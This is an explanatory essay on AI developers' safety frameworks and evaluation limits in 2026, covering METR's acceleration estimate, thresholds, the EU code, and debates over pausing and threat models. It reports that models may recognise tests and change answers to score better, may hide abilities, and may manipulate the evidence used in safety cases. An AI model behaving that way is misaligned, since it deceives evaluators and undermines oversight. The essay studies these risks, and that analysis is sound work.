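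METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, so the pace may or may not have doubled. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

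People who closely examined the evidence disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had crossed it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

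Anthropic then decided that it had met the threshold. In a newsletter article, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company based this decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. According to a document dated 9 November, Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are consistent because the policy lets Anthropic count progress it expects as well as progress already seen.

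Acting on a forecast gives the company more time to prepare, but outsiders can't easily check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said the removed details could help other developers speed up too.

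Crossing this threshold requires Anthropic to carry out the plan in the table and, if it redacts its risk reports heavily, to show an outside reviewer the fuller version. It does not require Anthropic to stop. Anthropic had already completed one part of the plan, which was to become better at finding ways past its own safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal for its biological weapons filters on 6 October 2026 and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October.

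### The European code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, sets out similar expectations for several companies. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable general-purpose models. Developers must always consider four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
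- loss of human control over a model
- cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Developers must also look for other serious risks. For each one they find, they write scenarios of how the harm could happen and use these to choose tests and estimate the risk. They also define measurable levels of risk based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one the model has not yet reached. This encourages developers to plan for the next level.

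The code applies the same approach to theft. Developers must say which attackers their security should withstand, including outside criminals and dishonest insiders, and must take account of how capable their models are likely to become. A company can't meet this requirement by saying it wants to be secure against everyone.

### Dangers nobody thought to test for

The scenarios help evaluators decide what to test, but they also limit what evaluators are likely to find. OpenAI designed its summer cybersecurity test to measure attacks on computers inside the test. It could build a test for attacks on outsiders only after the Hugging Face break-in.

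RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* reports OpenAI's acknowledgement that a fixed set of tests covers only known risks, and that a model may recognise a test and change its answers to get a better score. OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for failures, which should turn up some that people would miss. However, what these agents find depends on their access and resources, and it doesn't show how often a failure would occur in normal use.

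OpenAI has also given four outside organisations access to its models, code and training data. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI hopes they will find failures it had not anticipated. Outsiders may well think of new scenarios, but they have the same difficulty with dangers that nobody has imagined.

Anthropic states the assumption explicitly in its August *Risk Report* (2026), which includes the claim "Threat modeling is sufficient" in its case that misaligned models pose little risk. The limitations it lists for this case include that models may have more hidden ability than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow. In its prospectus, quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Anthropic warned investors that it might not correctly identify "which capabilities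 require restriction".

### When the tests become too easy

A good test can also stop being useful because models become too good at it. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks METR had at the time. In November, the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

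If an accountant tested the burglar from the earlier example on a series of locks and he opened them all, the accountant would learn only that he can open the hardest one. He might fail on the next lock or open a hundred more. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench likewise did not show the limit of its ability, which is one reason OpenAI's harder tests were useful.

A test that a model passes easily can still show that the model has crossed a threshold. But a developer choosing safeguards also needs some idea of how much more the model can do, and may have no test that measures this. The developer can add a safety margin, as nuclear regulators do, but it is hard to know how large the margin should be without a measurement.

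METR and others can write longer tasks, but these take more time and money to check. A task that would take a person three months also needs someone who can tell whether the model did it properly. Developers can partly avoid this problem by choosing safeguards that don't depend on a precise measurement, such as keeping a model off the internet, but those safeguards make the model less useful.

### When no safeguard is good enough

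On paper, OpenAI's rules require holding back High and Critical models. The European code requires developers to act if the risk is unacceptable, which can mean restricting a model or withdrawing it from the market.

Anthropic made a similar promise in the first version of its policy, which committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped this commitment in February 2026. One executive said unilateral promises made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

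Anthropic argues that the public cares about the total risk from all developers. Suppose five companies are building dangerous models and the chance of a catastrophe is 10%. One company pausing might lower it only to 9.5%, while all five pausing would lower it to 1%. If the company that pauses has the best protections, the risk might even rise, because less careful companies would then set the pace of development.

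This is a serious argument, but all five companies could use it, and if they did, the risk would stay at 10%. Anthropic responds by promising stricter measures when it is confident that other relevant developers are taking them too. It also requires its board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to approve a risk report when the argument about competitors plays a major part in a decision to proceed.

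*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not adopt similar commitments. Yudkowsky saw the change as confirmation that the policy had always been empty. A commenter on LessWrong's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted him and asked where he had said so beforehand. The change shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment when the drawbacks of keeping it seem too great.

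Anthropic may face more pressure of this kind now that it has sold shares to the public. Legal experts told NPR that the sale could make it harder for the company to delay a risky model. The trust can appoint four of the seven directors, but the founders and a majority of voting shareholders could together dissolve the trust.

### Slowing down before the threat exists

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. Slowing development is one of the measures that developers can take before an AI is finished, and it remains useful even if no barrier could contain the AI afterward.

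In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments do, and he rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. If he is right, the threat is addressable, but that doesn't show that any particular measure would be enough.

Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next major model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. At the pace METR measured, six weeks of work produce about as much progress as 11 weeks did before October 2025, so even a short delay gives safety researchers useful time. But the delay does not stop Anthropic's other research, and competitors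 can use the time to catch up.

Amodei therefore wants laws that would require every leading developer to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, undergo independent tests, and give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The laws would also limit the use of AI to build better AI and control the pace of development. Regulators could block a model's training if they judged the risk unacceptable. These laws would go further than a company's promise to pause, because competitors in the same country would have to pause too. They would not cover developers in countries that did not adopt them.

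OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its framework too. Its September paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argued that companies should have to document safety before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The eventual aim is a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

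### Three views of what to model

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, argues in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. He compares it to North Korea's ruler, Kim Jong Un, who has nuclear weapons and goals that conflict with most other people's, but has not destroyed the world. An adversary can be hostile and very capable and still have far less power than everyone else combined.

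On this view, a threat model should include the defenders' own AI systems and compare what each side controls. The comparison with Kim is limited because he presumably wants to survive and other countries can threaten him, while a machine might not respond to threats. The defenders also need AI systems that stay on their side. If thousands of copies of a model share a hidden fault, they could all fail at once, so having more copies would not help.

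The physicist Michael Nielsen worries more about power than about hostile machines. In *ASI existential risk: reconsidering alignment as a goal* (2025), he argues that a superintelligence would greatly speed up science and so make dangerous technologies easier to build. He is especially concerned about "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap ways to cause enormous harm. Even a machine that faithfully did what its user wanted could provide such a recipe to someone who would use it.

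The thresholds for chemical and biological weapons fit this view fairly well, since they depend on what a model enables people to do, not on its goals. Anthropic even recommends that the industry adopt controls on a developer's own chief executive. But the thresholds start from known kinds of weapons, and a recipe for ruin might come from a discovery nobody has made yet. Filters, like ARIA's gatekeepers, can't help once someone else releases an equally capable model without them.

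Other critics think thresholds leave out the most important case, a machine too capable for any available safeguard. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic looks good if its methods can solve the problems, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if they can't. MIRI's leaders believe those methods can't, so they want governments to stop the most advanced development.

Mowshowitz also relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that a separate Anthropic compliance framework places no binding limits on models the company uses only internally. Such limits matter because a company may use its strongest models for months before the public sees them. But the main frameworks do address these models. OpenAI's Critical level applies during development, and Anthropic's research threshold mostly concerns what happens inside the company.

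The critics have a stronger case about what happens after a model crosses the highest threshold. For its research threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. It warns that by then AI systems may be doing much of the research behind that argument and may be able to manipulate the evidence. Nobody yet knows how to make such an argument reliably for a model that is better than its examiners at finding flaws.
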